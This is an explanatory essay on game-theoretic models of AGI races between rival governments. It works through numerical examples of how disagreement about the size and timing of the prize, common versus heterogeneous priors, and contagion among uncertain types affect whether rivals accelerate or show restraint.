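# Technology race models in which rivals disagree about the size and timing of the prize

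## What a race model contains and what disagreement changes

A technology race model is a mathematical description of rivals who spend resources to develop an invention, where the first to succeed gets most or all of the reward. Economists began writing such models around 1980 to study how firms compete in research, and scholars of international security used similar games to study arms races. In the past decade, researchers have applied the same tools to artificial general intelligence (AGI). *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) defines AGI as AI that can substitute for human cognition on most or all tasks of economic or military relevance. The players are usually two firms or two governments, and the modeller treats each as a single decision-maker.

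In most race models, both players hold the same beliefs about what winning is worth and when somebody will win. In reality, one rival may think the prize is enormous and close while the other thinks it is modest or decades away. It isn't obvious whether such disagreement makes them compete more or less intensely.

### One race, two players

In a hypothetical race between two governments, North and South, the winner's position is worth 120 and the loser's is worth 20, in billions of dollars or any other unit. The prize is the difference, 100, because each side gets at least 20 whatever happens and only the gap gives it a reason to compete. Abraham and colleagues use the same structure, with a payoff $A$ for the country that gets AGI first and a smaller payoff $B$ for the other, which makes the prize $A - B$.

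Each government chooses a level of effort, and each unit of effort costs 1. A contest success function is the formula that turns the two efforts into probabilities of winning. A common one gives each side a chance equal to its share of the total effort. If North spends $x$ and South spends $y$, North wins with probability $x/(x+y)$, so if North spends 30 and South spends 10, North wins three times in four. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) trace this family of formulas to Gordon Tullock's 1980 work. Squaring both efforts first would make the contest more decisive, raising North's chance with the same 30 against 10 to nine in ten.

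North's payoff is what it gets for certain, plus its expected share of the prize, minus what it spends:

$$20 + 100\,\frac{x}{x+y} - x$$

North's best response to a given effort $y$ by South is the effort $x$ that maximizes North's expected prize minus its effort. North should increase its effort until one more unit adds exactly one unit of expected prize, which happens when $100y/(x+y)^2 = 1$, or $x = 10\sqrt{y} - y$.

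| South spends | North's best response | North's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 80% |
| 9 | 21 | 70% |
| 25 | 25 | 50% |
| 49 | 21 | 30% |
| 81 | 9 | 10% |

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices from which neither player gains by changing its own choice alone. Here, each government spends 25 and gets a payoff of 45. If one government alone changed its spending, its payoff would fall to about 44.4 at 20 or about 44.5 at 30. Both governments would be better off spending 5 each, because each would still win half the time and would keep 20 more.

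A dominant strategy is a choice that is best whatever the other side does. North has none in the table, since its best effort depends on South's. Suppose instead that each government can spend only 10 or 30. If South spends 10, North gets 60 by spending 10 and 65 by spending 30. If South spends 30, North gets 35 by spending 10 and 40 by spending 30. Spending 30 is therefore dominant for North and, by symmetry, for South. Both end with 40, though each would have had 60 if both had spent 10. This is a prisoner's dilemma, the term used in the title of the study by Abraham and colleagues.

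### When more effort provokes more, and when it deters

The middle column of the table rises and then falls. While South spends less than 25, a small increase by South makes North want to spend more, and economists call the two efforts strategic complements. Above 25, further increases make North want to spend less, and the efforts are strategic substitutes. When South spends 100, North's best response is to spend nothing.

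Extra effort has the most effect when the contest is close. The return to effort therefore rises when a weaker rival catches up and falls when a leading rival pulls further ahead. A single formula can make a player respond to a rival's progress with either more effort or less, so calling a race "escalatory" is not very informative without saying where the players stand.

In most recent models of AI races, the players' efforts are complements. Abraham and colleagues report that in all the games they analyse, a country wants to accelerate if it believes its rival will. They also describe the opposite case, the game of chicken, in which each country prefers to do what the other does not, but they judge its conditions generally unrealistic for AGI. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh assume that a player's proportional gain from advancing its own technology does not fall as its rival's technology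 advances. The older work on research races that they survey includes models in which a player who falls behind gets discouraged, which is substitution. Complements are common in the AI papers partly because the modellers assumed them, so their prevalence is weak evidence about how governments would behave.

### Adding time

So far the prize has arrived immediately. A later prize has to be discounted, which means valuing it less than an immediate one. At 5% a year, a prize of 100 is worth about 61 today if it comes in ten years and about 36 if it comes in twenty-one. This discounted value is the effective prize. Two governments that would value an immediate prize equally, but expect it at different dates, therefore assign it different effective values and can have very different incentives to compete for it.

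Nobody knows when a breakthrough will come, so modellers usually describe timing with a hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that the breakthrough arrives given that it has not arrived yet. With a hazard rate of 10% a year, the average wait is ten years, but there is a 35% chance of no breakthrough in the first ten years. In the version of Abraham and colleagues' model that runs over time, AGI has a fixed probability of arriving in each round, and the game ends when it does.

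Hazard rates also give one justification for the share-of-effort formula above. Suppose each unit of effort adds 0.2 percentage points to a side's yearly hazard rate. North, spending 30, has a rate of 6%, and South, spending 10, has 2%. Somebody breaks through at a combined rate of about 8% a year, and the chance that it is North is 6 out of 8, the same 75% as before. (Some AI papers use a hazard rate for disasters as well. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), the rate at which a catastrophe ends both firms' profits rises as the leading firm's capabilities outrun a safety threshold.)

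Now suppose the two governments disagree. North, the believer, expects the breakthrough almost immediately, while South, the sceptic, expects it in twenty-one years. North's effective prize is therefore 100 and South's is 36. South's best response becomes $6\sqrt{y} - y$, where $y$ now stands for North's effort. If North's effort is 25, South's best response is 5, compared with 25 if South shared North's view.

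If North assumes that South sees the world as it does, it expects South to spend 25 and spends 25 itself. But South spends only 5, and North's best response to that would have been about 17. North therefore overspends by roughly 8, even though it is right about the prize. Its mistake is in its second-order belief, its belief about what South believes, and a model with shared beliefs cannot represent that kind of mistake.

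### Why AGI raised the question

The twenty-one years roughly match the spread between early and late forecasts of AGI. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, now puts AGI at 2028 or 2029, according to *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* in Tom's Guide. In December 2025 he was still saying five to ten years. As of February 2026, forecasters on the prediction platform Metaculus gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2033, according to *Shrinking AGI timelines* by 80,000 Hours. The specialists whom the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* are at the late end, with a median date of 2050, conditional on AGI arriving before 2100.

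Part of this gap comes from differing definitions, which could lead two people who expect much the same thing to happen to give dates many years apart. The institute's panel was given a demanding definition. As Lee (2026) summarises it in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, AI must outperform professionals in the top tenth at 90% of non-physical work, for no more than five times the human cost. The Metaculus question requires robotic abilities but, as 80,000 Hours object, leaves out the ability to carry through long projects.

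The late dates also deserve some suspicion. The Forecasting Research Institute itself notes, in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, that experts and superforecasters (people with strong records in general forecasting) underestimated progress on three AI benchmarks. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against the previous eighteen months and found that superforecasters were among those who underestimated progress the most, while company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. These results are a reason to shift some weight towards earlier dates, but they don't remove the disagreement, and a player's effort depends on what that player believes, whether or not it is correct.

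Governments' beliefs are harder to determine than forecasters'. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes an American narrative in which the United States and China are already racing, but finds no obvious public sign that China is trying to reach superintelligence first. Abraham and colleagues cite evidence that the United States may care more about building frontier models and China more about spreading their use. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) relays an example from the American Enterprise Institute that points the other way: Eddie Wu, chief executive of the Chinese company Alibaba, announced a roadmap towards superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. But a company's plan does not show what its government believes, and a government's public silence is poor evidence that it has private doubts.

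People also disagree about the size of the prize, and agreeing on its timing would not settle this. The strongest case for racing is that the first to build AGI gains a decisive strategic advantage, roughly a lead so large that rivals can no longer resist it. Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), argue that losing the race would be much less frightening if AI gave no such advantage. Abraham and colleagues suggest that laggards may benefit from a pioneer's efforts, so that coming second could even be better. In the notation above, that would make $A - B$ negative, and nobody would want to be first. Roussel and colleagues represent the winner's advantage with a parameter that runs from 0, where winning brings no advantage, to 1, where the winner takes everything. Both states in their model share the same value of this parameter.

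### What the models have to answer

Disagreement between the players raises three questions. The first is whether one side's stronger belief makes the other escalate or withdraw. The believer will usually spend more, but the table shows that a rival's extra spending can raise or lower a player's own best effort, so the sceptic's reaction depends on where it starts. The second is what the sides learn from each other. A sceptic who watches a believer spend heavily might conclude that the believer has seen something the sceptic hasn't, or merely that the believer is an enthusiast. The right inference depends on whether they disagree because they hold different evidence or because they started from different assumptions. The third is what happens to safety if a player can go faster by cutting corners.

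Published work suggests that the expected date of the prize can by itself change whether developers act safely. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) simulates a population of developers who copy whichever strategies earn the most. Developers earn a small benefit in each round and a large prize for completing the last one. Those who skip safety work move faster but risk a setback that wipes out their gains. When few rounds remain, so that the prize far outweighs the income earned along the way, reckless developers take over unless the risk of a setback is very high (about 80% in the main example). When many rounds remain, safer strategies win out. The paper mentions that perceived timescales vary widely across fields and regions, but its model gives every developer the same number of rounds, so it doesn't cover a race between one developer who expects a hundred rounds and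 another who expects a million.

That limitation is typical. Abraham and colleagues state that their countries have the same perceptions of benefits and risks, and they list differing perceptions as future work. Both papers by Fudenberg and Koh give the two firms a common payoff function and a known risk of disaster; the doubt in *Racing to Ruin* is about whether the rival is rational. Other researchers have studied uncertainty about rivals' capabilities, which is a separate question. Han, Pereira and Lenaerts had already pointed out in 2019, in *Modelling and Influencing the AI Bidding War*, that each team might expect a different speed of reaching the first general AI system.

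Most published AI race models assume that rivals share the same beliefs about the prize, and they only partly answer the three questions. Some of the answers require extending the models by giving each player its own prize, expected date and view of the rival, then solving the game again.

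## Writing down the disagreement: size, timing and source

North and South can disagree about four things: how much the winner gets, how much the loser keeps, whether anybody can make the breakthrough at all, and how long it will take if somebody can. Write $A_i$ for what player $i$ thinks the winner's position is worth, $B_i$ for the loser's, $q_i$ for the chance that the breakthrough is possible, and $d_i$ for the discount that the expected wait imposes. The effective prize is then

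$$V_i = q_i\,d_i\,(A_i - B_i)$$

If the breakthrough turns out to be impossible, each side ends up in the same position whatever it spent, so that case adds nothing to the prize and only $d_i$ has to be worked out.

### Turning a date into a value

Suppose a player expects the breakthrough with a constant hazard rate $\lambda$ and discounts the future at a rate $r$. The probability density of an arrival at time $t$ is $\lambda e^{-\lambda t}$, and one unit received at that time is worth $e^{-rt}$ today. Adding up over all possible dates gives

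$$d = \int_0^\infty \lambda e^{-\lambda t} e^{-rt}\,dt = \frac{\lambda}{r+\lambda}$$

This is ordinary exponential discounting. The numbers that follow are illustrations, not published estimates.

Forecasters usually give a median date instead of a hazard rate. If the hazard $\lambda$ is constant and the median wait is $T$ years, then $\lambda = \ln 2/T$, or about $0.69/T$. A median of 2 years means a hazard of about 0.35 a year, and a median of 24 years means about 0.029. At a discount rate $r$ of 5%, the discount factors $\lambda/(\lambda + r)$ are 0.87 and 0.37. If both governments put the undiscounted prize at 100, the effective prize is 87 for the one that expects the short wait and 37 for the other, a ratio of about 2.4 that comes from timing alone.

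Counted from 2026, those waits end in 2028 and 2050, close to Hassabis's date and the median date from the Forecasting Research Institute's experts, respectively. The experts' date is conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, so using 2050 with $q = 1$ overstates how much they think is at stake.

Judging a sceptic by its median forecast can also understate its interest in the prize. If South were certain that the breakthrough would come in exactly 24 years, its factor would be 0.30. With a constant hazard and the same median, the factor is 0.37, even though the average wait is nearly 35 years. This is because the breakthrough has a 25% chance of coming in the first ten years, and an early prize loses little value to discounting.

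The ratio of 2.4 depends heavily on the discount rate. At 1% it falls to 1.3, and at 10% it rises to 3.5. It also depends on when the players pay. The factor above fits a player who pays for all its effort at the start. If a player instead pays $x$ every year until somebody succeeds, and wins with probability $s$, its payoff (leaving out what it gets for certain) is

$$\frac{\lambda (A-B)\,s - x}{r+\lambda}$$

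If effort affects who wins but not when, the denominator doesn't change the best choice of $x$. Yearly spending then depends on $\lambda(A-B)$, which is twelve times as large for the believer as for the sceptic. The believer can afford to spend a lot each year because it expects to pay for only a short time. The 2.4 figure is therefore the wrong benchmark for annual budgets.

### Different doubts, same effective prize

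Each version of South in the table below has an effective prize of about 37, but for a different reason.

| Player | Winner gets | Loser keeps | Chance it is possible | Median wait if possible | Effective prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 120 | 20 | 100% | 2 years | 87 |
| South, doubting the size | 62 | 20 | 100% | 2 years | 37 |
| South, expecting a soft landing for the loser | 120 | 78 | 100% | 2 years | 37 |
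| South, doubting that it is possible | 120 | 20 | 42% | 2 years | 37 |
| South, expecting a long wait | 120 | 20 | 100% | 24 years | 37 |

In a one-off contest with costs paid at the start, all four would spend the same amount, so nobody could infer their beliefs from their budgets. But they would react differently to news. Ten years without a breakthrough would cut the 42% to about 2%, while a player with a fixed belief in a hazard of 0.029 would carry on as before. A promise to share the technology with the loser would matter a great deal to North and much less to the South that already expects a soft landing.

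Another reason to separate the columns is that the date of a breakthrough is a fact, so rivals who predict different dates can't both be right, while the value of coming first depends partly on what a government wants. If North cares about global primacy and South mostly about domestic growth, their values of $A - B$ can differ without either being mistaken. Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, asks why economists accept that people have personal utilities but resist the idea that they have personal probabilities. The modeller doesn't have to answer that question when rivals value the prize differently because of their preferences, since those are differences in utility.

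### Does a rival's disagreement count as evidence?

For the factual part, the modeller has to decide why the players disagree. Suppose the breakthrough is either near, with a median wait of 2 years, or far, with a median wait of 24. Both governments start at 50% for each, a shared starting belief called a common prior. Each then runs a secret assessment that is right 80% of the time, with independent errors. North's result is "near" and South's is "far", so North now puts 80% on near and South puts 20%. With an undiscounted prize of 100, the effective prize is 77 for North and 47 for South.

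Now South learns, from a source it trusts, that North is at 80%. Under private information, a rival's disagreement is evidence, so South can work out what North's assessment found. That finding exactly cancels South's own, and South goes back to 50%. If North learns South's number too, it also returns to 50%, and both have an effective prize of 62.

Alternatively, suppose nobody has run any assessment, and North simply started at 80% and South at 20%. These different starting beliefs are called heterogeneous priors. When South learns North's number, it finds out what North believes but gets no evidence about the breakthrough, so the effective prizes stay at 77 and 47.

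*Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann, 1976) gives the classic result on the private-information case. It proves that if two people have the same prior, and their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal. Something is common knowledge if both people know it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end.

In the proof, each player's information divides the possible states of the world into cells of states that the player can't tell apart. Let $P$ be the smallest set of states that is common knowledge. It is made up of whole cells of player 1, and player 1's probability for the event $E$ is the same number, $q_1$, in every one of them (otherwise that number would not be common knowledge). So $p(E \cap P_j) = q_1\,p(P_j)$ for each cell $P_j$ in $P$, and summing over these cells gives $p(E \cap P) = q_1\,p(P)$. The same argument for player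 2 gives $p(E \cap P) = q_2\,p(P)$. Hence $q_1 = q_2$, which follows only because both players use the same $p$.

Two players can keep disagreeing even when each knows the other's probability. Aumann gives an example with four equally likely states, $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, and an event that occurs in $a$ and $d$. Player 1 can tell only whether the state is in $\{a, b\}$ or $\{c, d\}$. Player 2 can tell only whether it is $d$. If the true state is $a$, player 1's probability is 1/2 and player 2's is 1/3, and each knows the other's number. But player 2 can't rule out $c$, in which case player 1 would be unsure whether player 2 was at 1/3 or 1, so their disagreement can last. If player 2 announces 1/3 and player 1 then announces 1/2, player 2 can rule out $c$ and moves to 1/2 as well.

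Rival governments are far from this ideal, because Aumann's players have to trust each other's announcements and a government in a race may have reasons to mislead. So a long-running disagreement between two governments does not prove that their priors differ. Disagreement between forecasters who publish their reasoning and argue about it for years is better, though not conclusive, evidence of different priors. Aumann noted that people who respect each other's opinions still disagree, and that this might count against common priors. He added that each might suspect the other of a systematic bias in handling evidence.

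### The case for and against different priors

Aumann attributes the strict view to John Harsanyi, who argued in 1968 that people who have always received the same information have no rational basis for assigning different probabilities. *Rationality Requires Common Priors*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, defends a similar position.

The strict view is least convincing where there is little experience. In *Speculative Investor Behavior and Learning* (1995), Morris studies traders who are learning how much a new asset will pay out. They start from different but reasonable "ignorance priors", and each will pay extra for the chance to resell to a more optimistic trader. This can produce large bubbles while they are still learning. AGI resembles a new asset because there are no past cases that show how long it takes to build. Two well-informed people can pick different reference classes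 for the same evidence without either clearly lacking information the other has.

Heterogeneous priors also change what an equilibrium means. The players still correctly predict each other's actions, but each evaluates the results with its own beliefs, and both know this. With effective prizes of 87 and 37 in the share-of-effort contest from the previous section, North spends about 18 and South about 8. Both agree that North wins about 70% of the time. Judging by its own estimate of the prize, South thinks North should spend about 9 and is wasting the rest. North thinks South is spending too little. Each expected the other's spending, so neither learns anything from it.

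Under private information, a strategy is instead a rule that assigns an action to each thing a player might have learned. The standard solution is a Bayesian-Nash equilibrium, in which each player's rule is the best reply to the other's. A player that sees its rival act can use the rival's rule to infer what the rival knows, which can make their beliefs converge.

When players have heterogeneous priors, a modeller cannot report a single expected payoff, because the players disagree about the probabilities. Anyone who claims that a policy makes both governments better off therefore has to specify whose beliefs the calculation uses. Equilibrium still restricts behaviour, and *Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors* argues against the claim that "anything can happen" once modellers drop the common prior.

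Scholars of war have argued about this choice. Smith and Stam (2004), in *Bargaining and the Nature of War*, model two nations that bargain while fighting and have different priors about which would eventually win. Fey and Ramsay (2005), in a comment titled *The Common Priors Assumption*, object that differing priors explain too little. They ask what these differences are if they do not come from education, culture or experience. In their view, saying that nations fight because their priors differ is close to saying that nations fight because they like to.

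They also show that a common prior allows more disagreement than its critics suppose. Two rational players who agree can come to disagree after learning the same fact. In one example, country A wins a war in two of six equally likely states. Each country's private information leaves it with three possible states, only one of which is a win for A, so both put A's chances at 1/3. Then both learn that a particular state, in which A loses, is impossible. A had already ruled it out but B had not, so B's estimate rises to 1/2 while A's stays at 1/3.

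Smith and Stam (2006), in *Divergent Beliefs in “Bargaining and the Nature of War”*, reply that their approach helps to explain how rational actors with divergent beliefs might settle their disagreements through war. They have a point, since their 2004 model has implications beyond its starting assumption. For example, later disputes are less likely to turn violent after a long war than after a short one. The charge of tautology would be fair against a race model if the modeller inferred a government's optimism from its spending and then used that optimism to explain the spending. The charge is much weaker if the evidence for the beliefs comes from another source, such as forecasts written before the budget.

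In a later article, *Mutual Optimism and War* (2007), Fey and Ramsay prove that any finite game between rational players with different priors has a strategically equivalent game in which the players share a prior but process information imperfectly, and vice versa. They still prefer the version with imperfect processing because it gives a reason for the disagreement. Given the equivalence, whether the sceptic is "irrational" matters much less to someone who only wants to predict effort.

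### Can both sides be optimistic and rational?

That article is mainly about the old idea that wars happen because both sides expect to do well. Fey and Ramsay introduce their answer with a dice game. Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own number. If both agree to play, the player with the higher number wins 1 from the other, and each pays a small fee. If either refuses, nothing happens.

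Neither Alice nor Bob will play. Alice might at first want to play with a 4 or better, but Bob would reason the same way, so if he agrees he must have at least a 4, and her 4 can only tie or lose. She therefore needs at least a 5. Bob can follow that reasoning too, which makes a 5 a bad bet. That leaves only sixes, and two sixes would tie and cost both players the fee.

Their theorem covers any conflict with the same structure, in which the players share a prior, war is a public event, and either side can choose a settlement whose terms do not depend on who asked for it. Then war never happens in equilibrium. If it did, both sides would have to expect more on average from fighting than from settling, over the same states with the same probabilities. That is impossible because their chances of victory sum to 1, their shares of the settlement sum to 1, and fighting is costly.

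Slantchev and Tarar, in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War* (2011), reject the assumption that either side can choose peace. In their standard model, one state makes a single offer to a dissatisfied rival whose strength it doesn't know. Suppose a strong rival would win a war 75% of the time and a weak one 25%, and war costs each side a tenth of what they are fighting over. A strong rival accepts nothing below 65% of the disputed good, while a weak one accepts 15%. The first state does best with the low offer if it thinks the chance of facing a strong rival is below about 71%. War follows when it makes the low offer and the rival turns out to be strong, so it takes optimism on both sides. (Only one side lacks information here, and the rival's "optimism" is just its knowledge that it is strong.)

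They also show how much Fey and Ramsay's theorem depends on the option of choosing peace. Suppose war is worth 1/4 to each side and the settlement gives one side 4/5 and the other 1/5. The second side would rather fight, but the first can impose the settlement, so there is no war even though there is no uncertainty.

For technology races, Slantchev and Tarar's argument is stronger than Fey and Ramsay's. Fey and Ramsay's theorem applies where both sides must consent to conflict, a condition they say they chose to isolate one explanation of war. A race doesn't need both sides' consent, because South can't halt North's research programme by choosing to negotiate. It doesn't need mutual optimism either. In the previous section, two governments with identical beliefs each spent 25 on a prize of 100. Alice's habit of asking what Bob must have seen is the part of the dice game that carries over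 to races.

### Choosing between the two specifications

To choose how to represent the disagreement, a modeller can ask whether the sceptic would revise its own estimate if it credibly learned the believer's estimate and nothing else. If so, the modeller should use private information and a common prior; otherwise, heterogeneous priors are the better choice. The answer should reflect how the actual player would respond, even if it ought to respond differently. A government that dismisses its rival's forecasts as propaganda, for example, may not revise its estimate even when it should.

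It helps to try to name the evidence that one side has and the other lacks. This is often possible for the date of AGI, since a laboratory sees the results of its unreleased models before anyone else does, but it is much harder for the size of the prize. Nobody has secret data on whether the first country to build AGI would gain a decisive strategic advantage, because nothing like that has happened. A sensible model of the American and Chinese case might therefore give the two governments private signals about timing and different priors about size, so that each government revises its expected date when it sees the other hurry but keeps its own view of what winning is worth.

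## A two-choice race: racing because the rival is expected to race

Abraham and colleagues at RAND, an American policy research organisation, built a model of whether a government should speed up its AI programme when a rival has one too, a cruder question than how much to spend. In the model, exactly one of two countries will develop AGI, and each chooses either a baseline pace or an accelerated one without first seeing the other's choice. Accelerating means shifting resources away from reducing risk.

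The country that gets there first receives $A$ and the other receives $B$. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country still wins with probability $x$, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both pay a cost $c$, which stands for dangers such as misuse, loss of control over the AI, or war between great powers. One country's expected payoffs are:

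| | Rival stays at baseline | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **Stay at baseline** | $0.5A + 0.5B$ | $xA + (1-x)B - c$ |
| **Accelerate** | $(1-x)A + xB - c$ | $0.5A + 0.5B - c$ |

Whatever the rival does, accelerating raises a country's chance of coming first by $0.5 - x$. The value of that improvement is

$$d = (0.5 - x)(A - B)$$

If the rival is accelerating, the country already faces the loss $c$, so it gains $d$ by accelerating too. If the rival is at baseline, accelerating creates the danger, so the net gain is $d - c$.

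When $d$ is above $c$, both gains are positive and accelerating is a dominant strategy. Both countries accelerate, and each ends up worse off by $c$ than if both had held back, which is a prisoner's dilemma. When $d$ is below $c$, each country's best reply is to do what its rival does. This is a coordination game with two equilibria. Both countries prefer the one in which neither accelerates, but each will accelerate if it expects the other to.

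### When the two countries disagree

Abraham and colleagues give both countries the same view of $A$, $B$, $c$ and $x$. Letting each have its own takes only a line of algebra, though the result is an extension of their model and not something they published. If a country thinks its rival will accelerate with probability $q$, its expected gain from accelerating is

$$qd + (1-q)(d-c) = d - (1-q)c$$

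It therefore accelerates when $q$ exceeds $1 - d/c$.

Suppose North and South both put $c$ at 10 and $x$ at 0.3, and both think the loser keeps 20. North, the believer, thinks the winner gets 80, so its prize is 60 and its $d$ is 12. South, the sceptic, thinks the winner gets 40, so its prize is 20 and its $d$ is 4.

| | Rival at baseline | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **North stays at baseline** | 50 | 28 |
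| **North accelerates** | 52 | 40 |
| **South stays at baseline** | 30 | 16 |
| **South accelerates** | 24 | 20 |

North accelerates whatever it expects South to do. South accelerates only if it thinks the chance that North will accelerate is above 60%. If South knows North's beliefs, it is certain that North will accelerate, so it joins the race even though it considers the prize too small to justify the danger. A higher estimate of the prize wouldn't change South's choice, because its expectation about North is already enough to make it accelerate.

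Both countries would still prefer mutual restraint, since by their own estimates North would get 50 instead of 40 and South 30 instead of 20. North would gain 2 by breaking an agreement, so it would have to face a penalty of more than 2. South would comply voluntarily if it was at least 40% confident that North was complying too. In general, any moratorium would have to give each country confidence of at least $d/c$ that its rival was complying.

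Disagreement about the danger can have the same effect as disagreement about the prize. If South put $c$ at 3, its $d$ of 4 would make it accelerate whatever it expected North to do, even with its modest view of what winning is worth. If North were persuaded that $c$ is 20, it would hold back when it was at least 60% confident that South would too. A larger $c$ would also raise South's threshold, but never to 1, because in this model a country that is certain its rival will accelerate does so too, however much it fears catastrophe.

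That last result depends on a questionable assumption. Both countries bear the full $c$ if either accelerates, even if the other reaches AGI first. Suppose instead that they bear it only if the winner accelerated. Restraint against a rival that accelerates then leaves a chance $x$ of a safe outcome. The gain from accelerating becomes $d - xc$ against a rival that accelerates and $d - (1-x)c$ against one that doesn't. South's threshold rises from 60% to 75%, and a more sceptical South with a prize of 10 would never accelerate.

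Abraham and colleagues point out that two accelerating countries might create more danger than one. If South's joining in added more than 4 to the loss from that danger, South would let North race alone. If it added more than the original 10, each country would be keener to accelerate when its rival held back, which would make the two choices strategic substitutes. In *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict*, Baliga and Sjöström (2019) reach a related conclusion about military conflict, where the choices are strategic complements if conflict causes little loss and moving first is a large advantage, and substitutes otherwise. Whether racing provokes racing therefore depends partly on how much danger the second country adds to the first's, which neither country can observe in advance.

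### Adding timelines

In the version that runs over time, AGI fails to arrive in a given round with probability $p$. Until it arrives, the countries earn income from ordinary progress in AI. Each earns $C$ per round if both are at baseline and $D$ if both accelerate. If only one accelerates, it earns $F$ and the other earns $E$.

A country should expect $p/(1-p)$ rounds to pass without AGI, which is one round if $p$ is 0.5 and nine if $p$ is 0.9. In the simplest case, each country picks a pace and keeps to it until the end. Mutual restraint is then an equilibrium if

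$$d - c < \frac{p}{1-p}\,(C - F)$$

The left side is what a country gains in the race by accelerating alone, and the right side is the interim income it gives up by doing so.

In another example with invented numbers, both governments put $d$ at 6 and $c$ at 2, and staying at baseline earns 1 more per round than accelerating alone. The governments disagree only about the date. Accelerating alone is worth 4 in the race. North, with $p$ at 0.5, expects to lose 1 in income by doing so, so it breaks the mutual restraint. South, with $p$ at 0.9, expects to lose 9 and would have kept to the restraint.

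Now that North has accelerated, accelerating too would be worth 6 to South in the race, but South would lose $E - D$ in each of nine expected rounds. If $E - D$ exceeds about 0.67, South stays at baseline and North races alone. If it is smaller, both race.

South might have such a loss if it earns most of its income by spreading existing AI through its economy and would have to divert chips and engineers to the frontier. Abraham and colleagues suggest that China may care more about diffusion, which would put it in this position. But if a country that falls behind also loses customers in the meantime, $E$ could be below $D$, and waiting would be unattractive even if the country expects AGI late. The paper doesn't give values for any of the four interim payoffs, so it doesn't show which case is realistic.

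The model also leaves out discounting between rounds, but this is harmless because a discount rate would shrink future prizes and future interim income by the same factor, leaving the comparison unchanged. The same was true in the previous section for a player who pays every year. A more serious limitation is that $p$ doesn't depend on anyone's pace, so accelerating changes who wins but doesn't bring AGI any closer.

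Abraham and colleagues then let the countries react to each other. Under a grim trigger strategy, both stay at baseline until one accelerates, after which both accelerate for good. Restraint survives if

$$c + \frac{p}{1-p}(C-D) > (1-p)\,d + p\,(F-D)$$

With the numbers above, North now holds back if mutual acceleration would give it at least 1 less per round than mutual restraint (at exactly 1, it is indifferent). So even a country that expects AGI soon may cooperate if it fears retaliation.

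South can deter North only if it is willing to retaliate. If South's interim loss from accelerating is above 0.67, it would rather stay at baseline after North breaks the agreement, and North can work this out. The sceptic most willing to let a believer race alone is therefore the one that can't deter it. Abraham and colleagues assume in their formula that the rival retaliates. Their footnote deals only with the country that broke the agreement, which they assume would rather keep accelerating than return to baseline once its rival accelerates for good. Their two countries are identical, so that assumption also covers the country that retaliates. It no longer does when the two sides disagree about timing, because a country with a long timeline has more interim income to lose by retaliating.

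### How doubt spreads

So far we have taken $q$ as given. But South's estimate of what North will do should come from what it thinks North believes, including what North believes about South. Because of these second-order beliefs, governments can end up in a race that neither would otherwise have started.

Suppose $c$ is 10 and each government knows its own $d$ but thinks the other's is equally likely to be 12, 8.5, 6.5, 4.5 or 2.5. A government with a $d$ of 12 always accelerates, so each government must expect at least a 20% chance that its rival will accelerate. The type at 8.5 has a threshold of 15%, so it accelerates too, which raises the chance to 40%. The type at 6.5 has a threshold of 35%, so it also accelerates, and the chance rises to 60%. That is high enough for the type at 4.5 to accelerate, which raises the chance to 80%, high enough for the type at 2.5. All five types therefore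 accelerate, although four of them would have preferred mutual restraint.

The chain depends on the exact values. If the middle type's value were 5 instead of 6.5, that type would need a 50% chance of facing an accelerating rival before it would accelerate, but the chance would be only 40%. The three most sceptical types could then hold back in equilibrium.

Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, prove that a tiny chance of facing a committed racer can be enough to start this process. In their game, two countries decide whether to buy new weapons. A country loses $L$ if it is the only one unarmed and gains a small amount $\mu$ if it is the only one armed. Each country knows only its own cost of arming, $k$, and the two costs are independent. A country whose cost is below $\mu$ arms whatever it expects the other to do. Any other country would most like neither to arm,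 but would arm if it were sure the other would.

Let $F(k)$ be the probability that a country's cost is below $k$, and suppose that all countries below some cutoff $k$ arm. For a country exactly at the cutoff, the gain from arming is

$$F(k)\,L + (1-F(k))\,\mu - k$$

Baliga and Sjöström's multiplier condition is that $F(k)L \ge k$ for every possible cost $k$. If it holds, this gain is always positive, so countries with costs just above any proposed cutoff want to arm too. No cutoff can therefore hold, and the only equilibrium is for everybody to arm.

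For example, suppose a country loses 10 if it alone is unarmed and gains 0.08 if it alone arms, and its cost of arming is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 8. Only 1% of countries would arm whatever they expected their rival to do. But a 1% chance of facing such a country makes arming worthwhile at any cost below about 0.18, which applies to 2.2% of countries. Repeating this reasoning raises the share to 3.8% at the second step and to 100% by the fourteenth.

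In the two-choice race, the equivalent condition is that each type thinks its chance of meeting a keener rival is above its own threshold. Whether that is plausible for AGI depends on how much the governments know about each other. If each was fairly sure that the other's $d$ was close to 4, there would be too few keener types to start the chain. Baliga and Sjöström likewise find that the multiplier condition fails when uncertainty is small. The situation is dangerous when a government can't tell whether its rival regards AGI as an ordinary industrial technology, the key to world power or something in between.

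They also show that contagion cannot occur if one side's preferences are common knowledge. In the example, if South's cost were public and above about 0.18, there would be an equilibrium in which South stays unarmed and North arms only if it belongs to the committed 1%. One transparent country would therefore be enough to make peace possible. A democracy that debates its AI policy in public has an advantage, though it would still need to convince its rival that it has no secret programme.

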